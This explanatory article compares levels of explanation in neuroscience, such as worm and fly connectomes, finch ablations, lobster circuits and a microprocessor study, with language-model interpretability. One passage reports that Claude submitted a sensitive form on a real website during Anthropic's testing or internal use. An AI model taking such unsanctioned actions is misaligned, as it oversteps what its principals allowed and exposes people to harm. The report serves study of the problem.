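# From mechanism to behavior: the missing middle level of explanation in neuroscience and AI interpretability

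## What is the gap between mechanism and behavior?

A nervous system consists of many simple parts whose joint activity produces behavior. The same is true of a language model, the kind of neural network behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Scientists can study the parts by recording cells, tracing wiring or inspecting the numbers inside a network, or they can observe what the whole animal or model does. The explanation gap is that knowledge of the parts, however detailed, does not explain what the whole does and why. Neuroscientists have faced this gap for decades. It is newer in AI, where the field of mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behavior by the representations and computations inside it.

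The gap between mechanism and behavior remains even in the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, one of the simplest cases in biology. An adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons (nerve cells), and anatomists have mapped nearly all the connections among them. The map used for the simulations in *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (Sar, Patton and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,393 chemical synapses, where one neuron acts on another by releasing a chemical, and 890 gap junctions, which couple cells electrically. Yet the paper describes the exact relationship between the worm's wiring, neural activity and behavior as unresolved, and *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* (Emmons, 2024) notes that nobody yet knows what many of the neurons do.

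The same gap exists in language models. In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes things its model Claude did in testing and everyday company use that it should not have done. In one case, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, causing minimal harm. Anthropic did not anticipate this, even though it has every weight of Claude (the numbers set by training) and can run the model again and record whatever it likes. More complete data may therefore not be enough to close the gap for the worm, where biologists still mostly have to assume which synapses excite and which inhibit.

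Researchers in neuroscience and AI interpretability describe this gap in similar words. In *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ba (2025) writes that a theory linking neural computation to intelligent behavior "remains elusive" despite a decade of much better brain recordings, and treats this as a challenge common to brains and AI. In *The coming decade of digital brain research*, a plan with about a hundred signatories, Amunts, Axer and colleagues (2024) say that connecting cellular mechanisms to whole-system effects requires work at several scales at once.

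### Small, middle and large

Neuroscientists commonly sort the brain's parts into three scales, which Haueis (2014) describes in *Meeting the brain on its own terms*. The microscopic scale covers single cells and parts of cells, such as synapses. The mesoscopic scale, or mesoscale, covers assemblies of a few hundred to about 10,000 neurons, such as small circuits of cells that excite and inhibit one another, or the columns that anatomists distinguish in the cortex. The macroscopic scale covers whole areas, such as the hippocampus, and the networks that connect areas.

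The middle has been the hardest to observe. A fine electrode can pick out one cell, while a brain scanner measures blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue, each with around 5 million neurons. A stronger signal from a block does not show whether its cells are mostly exciting or mostly inhibiting each other. In 2014, Haueis thought the organizing principles of the mesoscale were largely unknown and wished for a "mesoscope" to study them. The tools have since improved. *Multiscale brain modeling* reports that wiring maps and optogenetics, a way to switch chosen cells on or off with light, have helped researchers map local circuits in detail. Working out how those circuits interact across large regions is still difficult.

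A language model has candidate counterparts for each scale, though the match is loose.

| Scale | In a brain | Candidate counterpart in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Micro | Single neurons and synapses | Neurons and weights |
| Meso | Assemblies of a few hundred to about 10,000 neurons; local circuits | Features, directions and circuits |
| Macro | Brain areas and networks of areas | The model's conduct: what it writes and does |

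An artificial neuron is a small calculation that takes in many numbers and puts out one. A weight sets how strongly one number influences another, so it is the closest equivalent to a synapse. A feature is a property that the network represents, such as "this text is in French", and a circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a computation.

The micro row can be enormous. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot put the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro online in November 2026, so anyone with enough storage can download them all. Moonshot lists the model in the "3T" class on its Kimi site, meaning it has about three trillion weights. That is roughly 400 million weights for every connection on the worm's map.

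"Mesoscale" in a language model refers to a level of description rather than a physical size. A brain assembly is a lump of tissue with a rough number of neurons, but a feature in a model may involve every neuron in a layer a little, and a circuit may link a few components many layers apart. Researchers also disagree about where the smallest level ends. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that a network's own neurons are already its interpretable parts. Many others have assumed that single neurons mix unrelated concepts, and they train a second network to extract sparse features.

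### What is inside a running model

A language model handles text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Most of what the layers add comes from attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and from neurons. The number a neuron puts out on a given input is its activation, and a layer's activations form an activation vector. These vectors carry rich information about what the model is computing, but Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, point out that a person looking at them sees only "lists of raw numbers".

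*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as adding its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. Real vectors have thousands of numbers, but a toy example can use two. If the stream at some token is (2, 3), the neuron's fixed vector is (0.5, −1), and its activation is 2, then the neuron adds (1, −2) and the stream becomes (3, 1).

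Each such pair of numbers is a point on a plane, and a direction is an arrow on that plane. The arrow involves one number if it lies along an axis and both if it slants. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the units researchers choose to analyze, defines slanted directions as weighted combinations of neuron activations. According to the survey, finding one takes extra tools because nothing in the network labels it.

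The simplest such machinery is a linear readout. It multiplies each activation by a coefficient, sums the results and adds a constant:

score = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

Here x is the activation vector, w is the direction and b shifts the threshold. Suppose a researcher has fitted w = (2, −1) and b = −4 on many labeled texts, so that a positive score means "French". The stream (3, 1) scores 2×3 − 1×1 − 4 = 1, so the readout gives French. The stream (3, 4) scores 6 − 4 − 4 = −2, which means not French. The first number is 3 in both streams, so it can't distinguish them on its own. Language model researchers call a trained readout like this a probe. Neuroscientists fit the same formula to the firing rates of recorded cells.

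Ablation is the other basic tool. Biologists learn what a worm's neuron does by killing it, with a laser or by genetic means, as Prakash, Van Auken and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic representation of neural circuit knowledge in Caenorhabditis elegans*, recount, and then watching what changes. In a model the researcher sets a component's activation to zero, or to its average, and runs the rest as usual. Mueller and colleagues give the general measure, the indirect effect:

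IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

In this formula, x is the model's input, z is the component under study, z₁ is its natural value, z₂ is the value the researcher forces on it, and m is the output of interest, here the score above. When the toy neuron has its natural activation of 2, the score is 1. When the neuron is set to zero, the stream stays at (2, 3) and the score is 4 − 3 − 4 = −3. The indirect effect is 1 − (−3) = 4, which is enough to flip the answer. A researcher could also flip it back by adding (1, −2) to the stream by hand while the neuron is at zero, which is called steering.

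### Marr's three levels

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr proposed sorting explanations by the kind of question they answer, rather than by the size of the parts they describe. His computational level concerns what problem a system solves and why. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps it uses to do so, and the implementation level concerns the physical material that carries out those steps. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) repeats Marr's example of bird flight, in which aerodynamics explains why a bird can stay in the air, and feathers, muscles and bones explain how it does.

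People understand computer memory at all three levels of computation, algorithm and hardware. *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience* (van Bree, 2023) describes its computation as storing information for later retrieval. The algorithm routes each request to an address, where the system reads or rewrites a binary symbol. The hardware is transistors that electric signals switch on and off. An engineer can move freely between these descriptions and can work out from the state of the transistors what the memory will return. DNA stores and reads out symbols by a similar scheme in a very different material, so the algorithm does not depend on transistors.

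The top level alone can predict surprising behavior. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies Marr's scheme to AI, starting from the fact that developers train a language model mainly to predict the next token. Such a model should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where commonness ought to be irrelevant. Experimenters tested this on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, by having it count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29, a rarer number in ordinary writing. Newer models may count far better, but the example still shows that an argument from the training objective can predict a strange pattern of errors without anyone examining the network's internals.

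However, it did not show how GPT-4 counts. According to van Bree, a mechanism must connect both of the lower levels, so neither a list of neurons and synapses nor an algorithm with no link to the cells is a mechanism. By that standard, the worm's map covers half of one level.

### Four things people call an explanation

Much confusion in both fields comes from the word "explain", which can mean at least four things: predicting what a system will do, controlling it, locating the parts that matter, and showing how those parts produce the result. A researcher can do one without the others.

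Prediction is the easiest to mistake for understanding. In Van Bree's example, the pointer on a speedometer predicts a car's speed very well, but someone who knew only about the pointer would know nothing about engines. Language models are a more extreme case, since a copy of a model run under the same conditions predicts the original almost perfectly and explains nothing. *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience* (2026) describes the resulting tension in brain research, where a large black-box model might predict an outcome more accurately than a model a scientist can reason about. Linear readouts call for the same caution, because information can be present in a system and play no part in its behavior. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite work on human vision in which experimenters could decode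 the category of a seen object from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predicted how people categorized it.

Control is a stronger test because it requires that a change inside the system alter what the system does, but it doesn't explain why the change has that effect. A researcher who adds a direction to a model's activations and gets fewer refusals may not know what mechanism the direction affects. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an intervention that steers one model on a task may also fail on another model or in another setting.

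Ablation is the usual way to locate the parts that matter, but its results are harder to interpret than they look. Hu and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers briefly silenced a song region in zebra finches, and the birds' singing broke down at once. When researchers destroyed the region permanently, the singing suffered for a while and then recovered. The sudden silencing had disrupted downstream circuits, so its effect overstated what the region itself contributed. Similarly, later components in a language model can partly compensate for a removed attention head, by an amount that varies with the input.

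To show how the parts produce the result, one has to know what each part does and how the parts depend on one another. Hu and colleagues cite a good example, a 2016 study of mice by Li and colleagues. The mice had to remember a planned movement through a delay, while neurons in a motor area on both sides of the brain carried activity that predicted the movement. The two sides might have kept redundant copies of the plan, or each might have needed the other to maintain it. When the researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity departed from the right pattern but quickly returned to it. When they silenced both, the pattern had not returned by the end of the delay. So either side can hold the plan, and a side that loses it can recover it from the other.

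That account passes the test van Bree favors, because one can use it to work out what would have happened if things had been different. It is a mesoscale description, since its parts are two populations and the link between them rather than individual cells.

### How much detail does a useful explanation need?

The mouse result suggests that an explanation can leave out most of the detail, and physics gives this idea some general support. *Spontaneous Brain Activity Emerges from Pairwise Interactions in the Larval Zebrafish Brain* notes that in many physical systems, most of what happens at the small scale has a negligible influence on the large scale, so a scientist studying the whole can ignore it. But it is hard to know in advance which details are negligible. For example, an average over a million neurons may describe sleep well but be useless for explaining why a particular animal turned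 left.

In AI the question has become practical because a fully detailed explanation takes so much effort. Researchers have traced circuits for narrow tasks in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a substantial gap between this work and an explanation of planning or deception in the largest systems. Two leading teams have changed their priorities. Google DeepMind's interpretability group announced in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could attack directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported that Anthropic's team, which had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, now puts more weight on near-term safety work and on describing models at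 different levels of abstraction. Cammarata, by contrast, thinks recent work on neurons shows that the outlook for studying a network's own parts is much better than the field had feared.

How much detail an explanation needs depends on its purpose. To stop Claude from submitting another sensitive form, Anthropic might need only a readout that gives a high score shortly before such an action, even if nobody knows why it works. To explain why Claude submitted the last one, the company needs to identify at least the parts of the model that caused it to do so. To be confident about how Claude will behave in untested situations, it may need to know how those parts work together, or a coarser description may be reliable enough.

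## Why has knowing the cells and the wiring not explained what brains do?

In 1986 John White and colleagues published a wiring map, or connectome, of the roundworm's nervous system, traced from electron microscope images. It had a large gap in the nerve cord along the worm's belly, which later work filled. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* states that a connectome is likely necessary for understanding a nervous system but may not be sufficient on its own. Experiments have since revealed several reasons why it is not sufficient, some of which would remain even if the map were perfect.

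### What wiring predicts in worms and flies

A connectome shows which neurons connect and at how many synapses, but not how strong or fast each connection is, and often not whether it excites or inhibits. For example, the worm neuron AFD has the molecular machinery to inhibit its partner AIY, but it excites AIY because it also signals with peptides (short chains of amino acids).

To see how signals travel between neurons, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) engineered worms whose neurons switch on under a pulse of light and glow when active (*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*). Every 30 seconds they stimulated one neuron in the head while a microscope recorded the others, in 113 worms for up to 40 minutes each. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. By a strict statistical test, 1,310 of these pairs showed a reliable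 response.

They then checked what the wiring would have predicted. In their simulation, the strength of each connection came from the connectome and its sign from gene expression, and signals could spread along every path. Pairs with a large simulated response did tend to have a larger real one. But the simulation was very poor at predicting the size of the responses. The usual score for such a prediction is

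R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is a measured response, ŷ is the predicted one and ȳ is the average of all the measured ones. A perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0. The wiring-based simulation scored below 0. When Randi and colleagues fitted the strengths and signs to their measurements, without allowing any connections that were missing from the map, the score improved but was still poor.

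One reason is that neurons also communicate without synapses, by releasing peptides that drift through the surrounding fluid to other cells. The worm neuron RID has only a few, weak outgoing connections, and the wiring-based simulation predicted no response to it in three types of neuron that responded strongly in real worms. In mutants that can't release peptides normally, the three responses shrank or disappeared. Across the whole head, the mutants' activity matched the wiring somewhat better than ordinary worms' activity did, but still not well.

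The engineered worms were sluggish, and the researchers held them still during recording, so signals in a healthy crawling worm may differ. The simulation also relied on guesses about timing. However, some of the mismatch is visible without simulation, since many directly connected pairs of neurons showed no response. The measured map also predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the wiring did, so the activity was not simply too noisy to predict. Newer worm models only partly take these findings into account. Sar and colleagues note that their simulations leave out signaling outside synapses, while *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* compares its simulated responses with the measured ones.

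Connectomes have done much better in the fruit fly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated about 127,400 neurons of the fly's brain with a simple rule. Each neuron adds up the signals it receives, the total leaks away over time, and the neuron fires if the total reaches a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the size of the signal, and the chemical that the sending neuron probably releases determines whether the signal excites or inhibits the receiving neuron. The effect of a single synapse was the only adjustable setting, and the others came from earlier work.

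The researchers tested the simulation on feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the mouthpart it eats with, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. Activating the simulated sugar-sensing neurons made MN9 fire in every run, but after the researchers shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only 1 run of 100. They then activated 106 types of neuron, both in the simulation and, using light, in living flies. The simulation predicted that 11 types would drive MN9, and activating 10 of these made flies extend the proboscis. So did activating 4 of the other 95 types.

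That is 101 right answers out of 106, but only 14 types had any effect, so answering "no" every time would have scored 92. The simulation found 10 of those 14 with one false alarm, which is more impressive than the overall score.

Some of the simulation's errors have a likely explanation. A neuron type called Phantom inhibits another inhibitory type, so activating it probably reduces the inhibition of feeding. In the simulation, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so there was no inhibition to reduce. Another type, Usnea, has a strong effect on feeding that the simulation missed entirely. When Usnea neurons alone lacked a working copy of a gene needed to make peptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea were silent. This suggests that the fly connectome misses some of the same chemical signaling as the worm's.

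Motion detection is harder to predict from wiring, because the circuit has to compare what the eye sees now with what it saw a moment ago, and a connectome gives no timings. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a network of 45,669 neurons, of 64 types, with the fly's own connections. They trained the 734 unknown values until the network could track motion in video, without using any recordings from flies. They did this 50 times and examined the ten networks that performed best.

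Together, those ten networks correctly predicted the light or dark preference of all 32 cell types for which it was already known. They also identified the neurons that respond to motion in particular directions. Networks with the real wiring but random values still predicted light and dark preferences well, but they predicted direction preferences poorly. Networks trained on the task but given only a rough outline of the wiring, listing which cell types connect, predicted neural activity poorly. So the detailed wiring was useful, but predicting responses to motion also required knowing what the circuit is for.

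Researchers disagree about how far the wiring lets signals spread across the whole fly brain. Some analyses find short paths between almost any two neurons, which could let signals spread widely. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* concludes from a mathematical model of the same wiring that activity should mostly stay within small, independent circuits. It adds that only experiments on living flies can settle the question.

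Work on the mouse is much further behind. The MICrONS consortium's map, published in 2025, covers about a cubic millimeter of visual cortex and includes activity recordings from tens of thousands of the neurons it maps. It showed that neurons with similar responses tend to connect to one another. This rule about wiring is useful, but it is far from enough to predict what a mouse will do.

### Different circuits can produce the same rhythm

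Even if biologists could measure every connection strength, they would still have to work out which ones matter. Some of the best evidence for this comes from the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons that drives stomach movements in lobsters and crabs. Part of the ganglion produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons repeatedly fire bursts in a fixed order.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated this circuit with three model neurons, a pacemaker and two followers called LP and PY, connected by seven synapses. They tried each synapse at five or six strengths, from absent to strong enough to hold the receiving cell almost fixed. They also used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, with different electrical properties. They simulated all 5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000 possible circuits.

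About 4 million of the circuits, or 20%, fired in the right order. A stricter test used recordings from 99 lobsters. A circuit passed if each of 15 features of its rhythm, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts, fell within the range measured in the animals. In all, 452,516 circuits passed, or 2.2% of the total.

The circuits that passed had very little else in common. All 150 combinations of model neurons appeared among them, and six of the seven synapses ranged over every strength tested, including zero. In one pair with almost the same rhythm, every value the researchers compared differed at least threefold. Conversely, circuits with identical synapses could produce very different rhythms if their neurons differed.

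Still, almost 98% of the circuits failed the test, and a change in one value has to be balanced by changes in others. Because different sets of values can produce the same rhythm, you can't tell from a precise list of one animal's synapse strengths which of them the rhythm depends on. In the simulations, the synapse from LP to PY almost always had to be weak, and the pacemaker's own rhythm largely set the speed of the whole circuit. These two facts explain more about the rhythm than the full list of values does, and they are much easier to state.

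The simulations show which circuits could work, and these may vary more than the circuits real animals have. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues drew on their own experiments and models to question whether a database of simulated circuits is the right way to learn how much real ones vary. Later simulations have shown the same kind of spread. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, which used a simpler model, 7 of the 15 parameters covered more than 94% of the allowed range even among circuits with closely matched rhythms.

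Circuits that look the same may also react differently to a disturbance. According to *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*, injecting current into such circuits can reveal differences that don't show in their normal output. An explanation that covers the normal rhythm may therefore fail when conditions change, such as when the animal gets warmer or is given a drug.

### Silencing a region and destroying it can give different answers

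Experiments on zebra finches show why ablation is hard to interpret. The birds' song survived the loss of a brain region called Nif, but not its sudden silencing. Nif sends excitatory signals to HVC, which is thought to generate the timing of the song. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, silenced Nif in five birds with a drug that wears off. The birds still sang, usually within 20 minutes, but their song was badly degraded and resembled the babbling of young birds just starting to learn.

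In five other birds, the researchers destroyed Nif, and the song was close to normal when the birds sang again two days later. The birds had not practiced in between, so they had not relearned the song, and something must have recovered instead.

To see what it was, the team tried to destroy Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC, and succeeded in 4 of 11 birds. HVC's background activity dropped at once and recovered over several hours. Some of the birds' first songs were severely degraded, but by the second day the song had reliably recovered, and so had the pattern of HVC activity during singing. The researchers suggest that neurons in HVC became easier to excite, making up for the lost input. In a simulation, this kind of adjustment was enough to restore the sequence of activity.

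So the song is not stored in Nif. Silencing Nif ruins the song because HVC suddenly loses an input it has adapted to.

The same team found a similar result in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing part of the motor cortex with the drug disrupted the skill, but rats that had lost the motor cortex altogether could still perform it when tested 5 to 10 days later. In one rat that went through both procedures, the drug disrupted the lever presses, but the rat did well ten days after the permanent damage.

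Still, permanent damage can hide a part's contribution, so it isn't always the better test. *Methods matter* describes two areas of the primate brain that can each trigger rapid eye movements. Losing one area causes only temporary trouble with these movements, while losing both causes lasting trouble. Someone who destroyed only one area and tested the animals much later might conclude that it has nothing to do with eye movements.

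The effect of a disturbance may also depend on how long it lasts and what it targets. In *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, researchers used light to disturb Nif's connections in HVC for 200 milliseconds at a time while four birds sang, and measured no change in the song. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* reports that birds' songs fell apart after researchers permanently muted inhibitory neurons in HVC, but later recovered even though the activity there only partly returned to its old pattern. The recovered birds may be another case of different circuits producing the same behavior.

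### Complete data on a microprocessor

To test whether better recordings would reduce these problems, Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied neuroscience's standard methods to the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers already understand completely. It ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and worked out the connections among its 3,510 transistors, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it exactly and record from or remove any part of it. They treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviors.

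Engineers explain such a chip as a repeating cycle of fetching an instruction from memory, decoding it and carrying it out, for example by adding two numbers held in small stores called registers. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the methods of neuroscience would produce anything like this explanation.

| Method | What it returned | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Analyzing the wiring | Groups of transistors with similar connections, some with a recognizable role | The chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups did not show how it works |
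| Removing transistors one at a time | 1,565 removals had no effect, 1,560 stopped all three games, and the others stopped only some | Transistors carry out basic operations such as addition, and none is specific to a game |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with screen brightness | A few transistors with a strong preference for certain brightness levels | The five displayed examples had no direct role in setting brightness |
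| Measuring correlations | Weak links between pairs but strong coordination across many transistors | Brains give similar results, so the pattern reveals little about how the parts interact |
| Averaging activity over small areas | Rhythms that resemble brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one area's past activity helps predict another's (Granger causality) | Some real influences between areas | It also returned a false link and missed a real one |
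| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | The patterns did not show how the chip processes information |

Some of these results are correct, and a few are useful clues. The clock and the read-write signal, for example, are important to how the chip operates. But none of the methods came close to revealing the cycle of fetching, decoding and carrying out instructions. The removal results are the most misleading, because a researcher could use them to claim to have found a "*Donkey Kong* transistor".

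Jonas and Kording acknowledge that brains differ greatly from chips. A chip is deterministic, while neurons are noisy and vary much more. They argue that this ought to make the chip easier to understand, so a method that fails on it deserves suspicion. Their argument is less convincing for methods that rely on features brains have and chips lack. If a brain area is more specialized than a patch of silicon, averaging over the area could be more informative.

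The choice of behavior is a bigger weakness. Nobody played the games, and the simulation covered only the first moments, as each game started up. A game also uses many of the chip's operations at once. Jonas and Kording say that removing transistors might have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single calculation, but choosing that test would require already knowing that the chip does calculations.

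### Does behavior have to come first?

Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017) argue from this in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* that researchers should usually work out what an animal is doing, and what steps the task requires, before they look for the neurons responsible. An engineer who wanted to copy the games console would start by studying what moves on the screen in its games, how the score changes and how the machine responds to the joystick. Asking which part of the chip does what would be productive only after that.

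Krakauer and colleagues argue that different circuits can produce the same behavior, so studying one circuit may not reveal the general principle. They also object to treating causes as explanations. When switching off a circuit stops a behavior, researchers often conclude that the circuit "underlies" or "mediates" the behavior. Krakauer and colleagues say these verbs only restate the result and hide the fact that nobody has explained how the circuit produces the behavior.

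Their best example is how a barn owl locates a sound in the dark. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. In 1948 the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed how a brain could use this difference. Signals from the two ears travel along paths of different lengths to a row of detectors, each of which fires only if both signals arrive together. If the sound reaches the left ear 100 microseconds early, the detector that fires is the one whose path from the left ear takes 100 microseconds longer than its path from the right. The detector that fires therefore indicates the sound's direction.

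Researchers later found paths and detectors of this kind in the barn owl. Krakauer and colleagues doubt that anyone would have recognized them without Jeffress's idea, no matter how many neurons they recorded. Gerbils solve the same problem differently, and comparing the two methods makes sense only to someone who knows what problem they solve.

Van Bree describes the view that starting with neural data helps researchers avoid old and possibly mistaken assumptions about the mind. The fly feeding simulation gives this view some support. Nobody knew whether a group of taste neurons called Ir94e affected feeding. The simulation indicated that they discourage it, but too weakly to stop a fly from responding to strong sugar, and experiments on flies confirmed both points. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, uses wiring to predict that six types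 of fly neuron help the fly see shapes, a prediction others can now test.

Both of these projects still took behavior into account. Shiu and colleagues chose feeding because biologists already knew a lot about it, including which neurons detect sugar and which muscles move. Lappalainen and colleagues needed a task before they could use the wiring to predict responses to motion. Studies may not always have to start with behavior, but it is hard to find a successful one that didn't consider it.

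### The fly's compass

The fly's sense of direction is one of the clearest cases in which studying a neural circuit has explained a function. A fly keeps track of which way it is facing, even in the dark, using a few dozen neurons whose branches form a ring in the middle of its brain. At any moment the neurons in one part of the ring are active, and this bump of activity moves around the ring as the fly turns, like a compass needle.

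The wiring helps explain how this works. Active neurons excite their neighbors and, by way of other cells, inhibit the rest of the ring, so only one bump survives. Two more sets of neurons receive the bump's position and send it back to the ring shifted slightly, one set clockwise and the other counterclockwise. When the fly turns, one set becomes more active than the other and pushes the bump around the ring. When the fly stops turning, the two sets push equally and the bump stays put. Experimenters have used light to create a bump in a new place, and the old one disappeared, as expected if the ring can hold only one.

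This account meets the standard that the microprocessor results did not, because it shows how the parts produce the result and what would happen if one changed. For example, if only one of the two shifting sets worked, the bump should follow turns in one direction better than in the other. Wiring is also helping to explain what sets the compass. Garner, Kind and colleagues (2024) used it in *Connectomic reconstruction predicts visual features used for navigation* to predict what flies look at to find their way. But experience changes some of the connections in this circuit, as Randi and colleagues point out, so a map of one fly's wiring may not show how another fly's compass responds to the same landmark.

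The compass doesn't refute Krakauer and colleagues either. Theorists had proposed rings like this in the 1990s to explain neurons in rats that fire when the animal faces a particular way, so fly researchers had a good idea of what to look for. From the wiring, they then learned how the fly builds such a ring and moves the bump around it. It also helped that the circuit represents only a single angle and is laid out almost like a picture of it. Even here, a researcher has to look at the activity of the whole ring to tell which way the fly is facing, because no single neuron is enough.

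## What do descriptions of whole neural populations explain?

Most brain areas lack the convenient layout of the fly's compass, and what their neurons represent together may not be visible in any single neuron. Neuroscientists therefore turned to population analysis, in which they treat the activity of many neurons at one moment as a single pattern and study how that pattern changes.

For much of the twentieth century, neuroscientists recorded one neuron at a time and looked for what made it fire, such as a bar of light at a certain angle or a face. Some theorists proposed that the brain represents an object with cells dedicated to it. Hu and colleagues describe how neuroscientists later turned to the information that many cells carry jointly. For example, a neuron in a monkey's motor cortex fires most for one direction of reach but also fires for neighboring directions, so its firing rate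 alone leaves the direction uncertain, but many such neurons together can determine it.

A toy example shows how this is possible. Suppose two neurons respond to two properties of a picture, A and B. Neuron 1 fires at A + B above its resting rate, and neuron 2 fires at A − B. One picture has A = 5 and B = 2, so the neurons fire at 7 and 3. Another has A = 4 and B = 3, so they fire at 7 and 1. Neuron 1 responds identically to both pictures, even though A differs. Neuron 2 has the same problem with other pictures, since A = 6 and B = 3 would also make it fire at 3. But half the sum of the two rates is always A:

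½[(A + B) + (A − B)] = A

Half the difference is always B. Each of these is a linear readout, and a third neuron could compute A by receiving both signals with equal weight.

### Neurons that respond to combinations

Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain involved in planning and following rules, respond to several things at once. According to Hu and colleagues, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues showed in 2013 that they could decode the variables of a monkey's task from the population's activity even after excluding the neurons that were individually selective for those variables. A researcher who looked only for neurons dedicated to a single variable would have missed that information.

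Neuroscientists call this property mixed selectivity, and usually use the term for responses that are more than sums like A + B. Suppose A and B are each either present (1) or absent (0), and the animal should press a button when exactly one of them is present. No weighted sum of neurons 1 and 2 can signal when to press. For any such sum, the output for "both" plus the output for "neither" must equal the output for "A alone" plus the output for "B alone". But the task requires the first two outputs to be low and the last two to be high, so the two totals can't be equal.

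Adding a neuron 3 that fires at 1 only when both A and B are present solves the problem. The readout "neuron 1 minus twice neuron 3" gives 0 for neither, 1 for A alone, 1 for B alone and 2 − 2 = 0 for both. Neuron 3 mixes A and B nonlinearly, because its response to both together is not the sum of its responses to each alone. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, a 2022 review, reports that experimenters have rarely found purely additive mixing. *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes* (2025) describes how nonlinear mixing also lets one population carry several variables while a simple readout of one suffers little interference from the others.

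Neural populations can contain both dedicated and mixed neurons. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* (2024), monkeys judged whether two numbers were the same. Some prefrontal neurons responded only to number, some only to the decision, and others to combinations. Population activity represented the decision along a few dimensions that did not depend on which numbers the monkey had seen, so a readout of "same" or "different" also worked for new pairs.

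### Activity as a moving point

To study how a neural population's activity changes over time, researchers use a state space, which has one axis for each neuron's firing rate. The rates of 100 neurons at one moment are a single point in a 100-dimensional space, and the point traces a path as the rates change. Because neurons' firing rates often rise and fall together, a few directions in this space can capture much of the variation. A standard method, principal component analysis, finds the directions along which activity varies most.

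The path might follow a rule. In general form the rule is

dx/dt = f(x) + u

where x is the state, dx/dt is how fast and in what direction it is changing, f is the part of the change that depends on the present state, and u is input from outside. Researchers suggested this view of the motor cortex as early as 1992, but the Simons Foundation (2020) notes that it was hard to test without recordings from many neurons.

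One simple rule produces rotation:

dx₁/dt = −ωx₂ and dx₂/dt = ωx₁

If the state starts at (1, 0), x₂ begins to rise, which makes x₁ fall, and the state travels around a circle. The starting point determines the size of the circle and where on it the state begins, while ω sets the speed. Plotted over time, each coordinate traces a wave.

In *Neural population dynamics during reaching* (2012), Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues reported rotations like this in monkeys reaching for targets on a screen. Each monkey saw the target and then waited for a signal to reach, which gave it time to prepare. The team recorded 469 neurons with single electrodes in four monkeys, and made another 364 recordings with implanted arrays in two of them. Each of the nine data sets covered 27 to 108 kinds of reach, some straight and some curving around barriers. The researchers averaged each neuron's activity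 over repetitions of the same reach, reduced the population's activity to six dimensions, and found the plane within those six that showed the strongest rotation.

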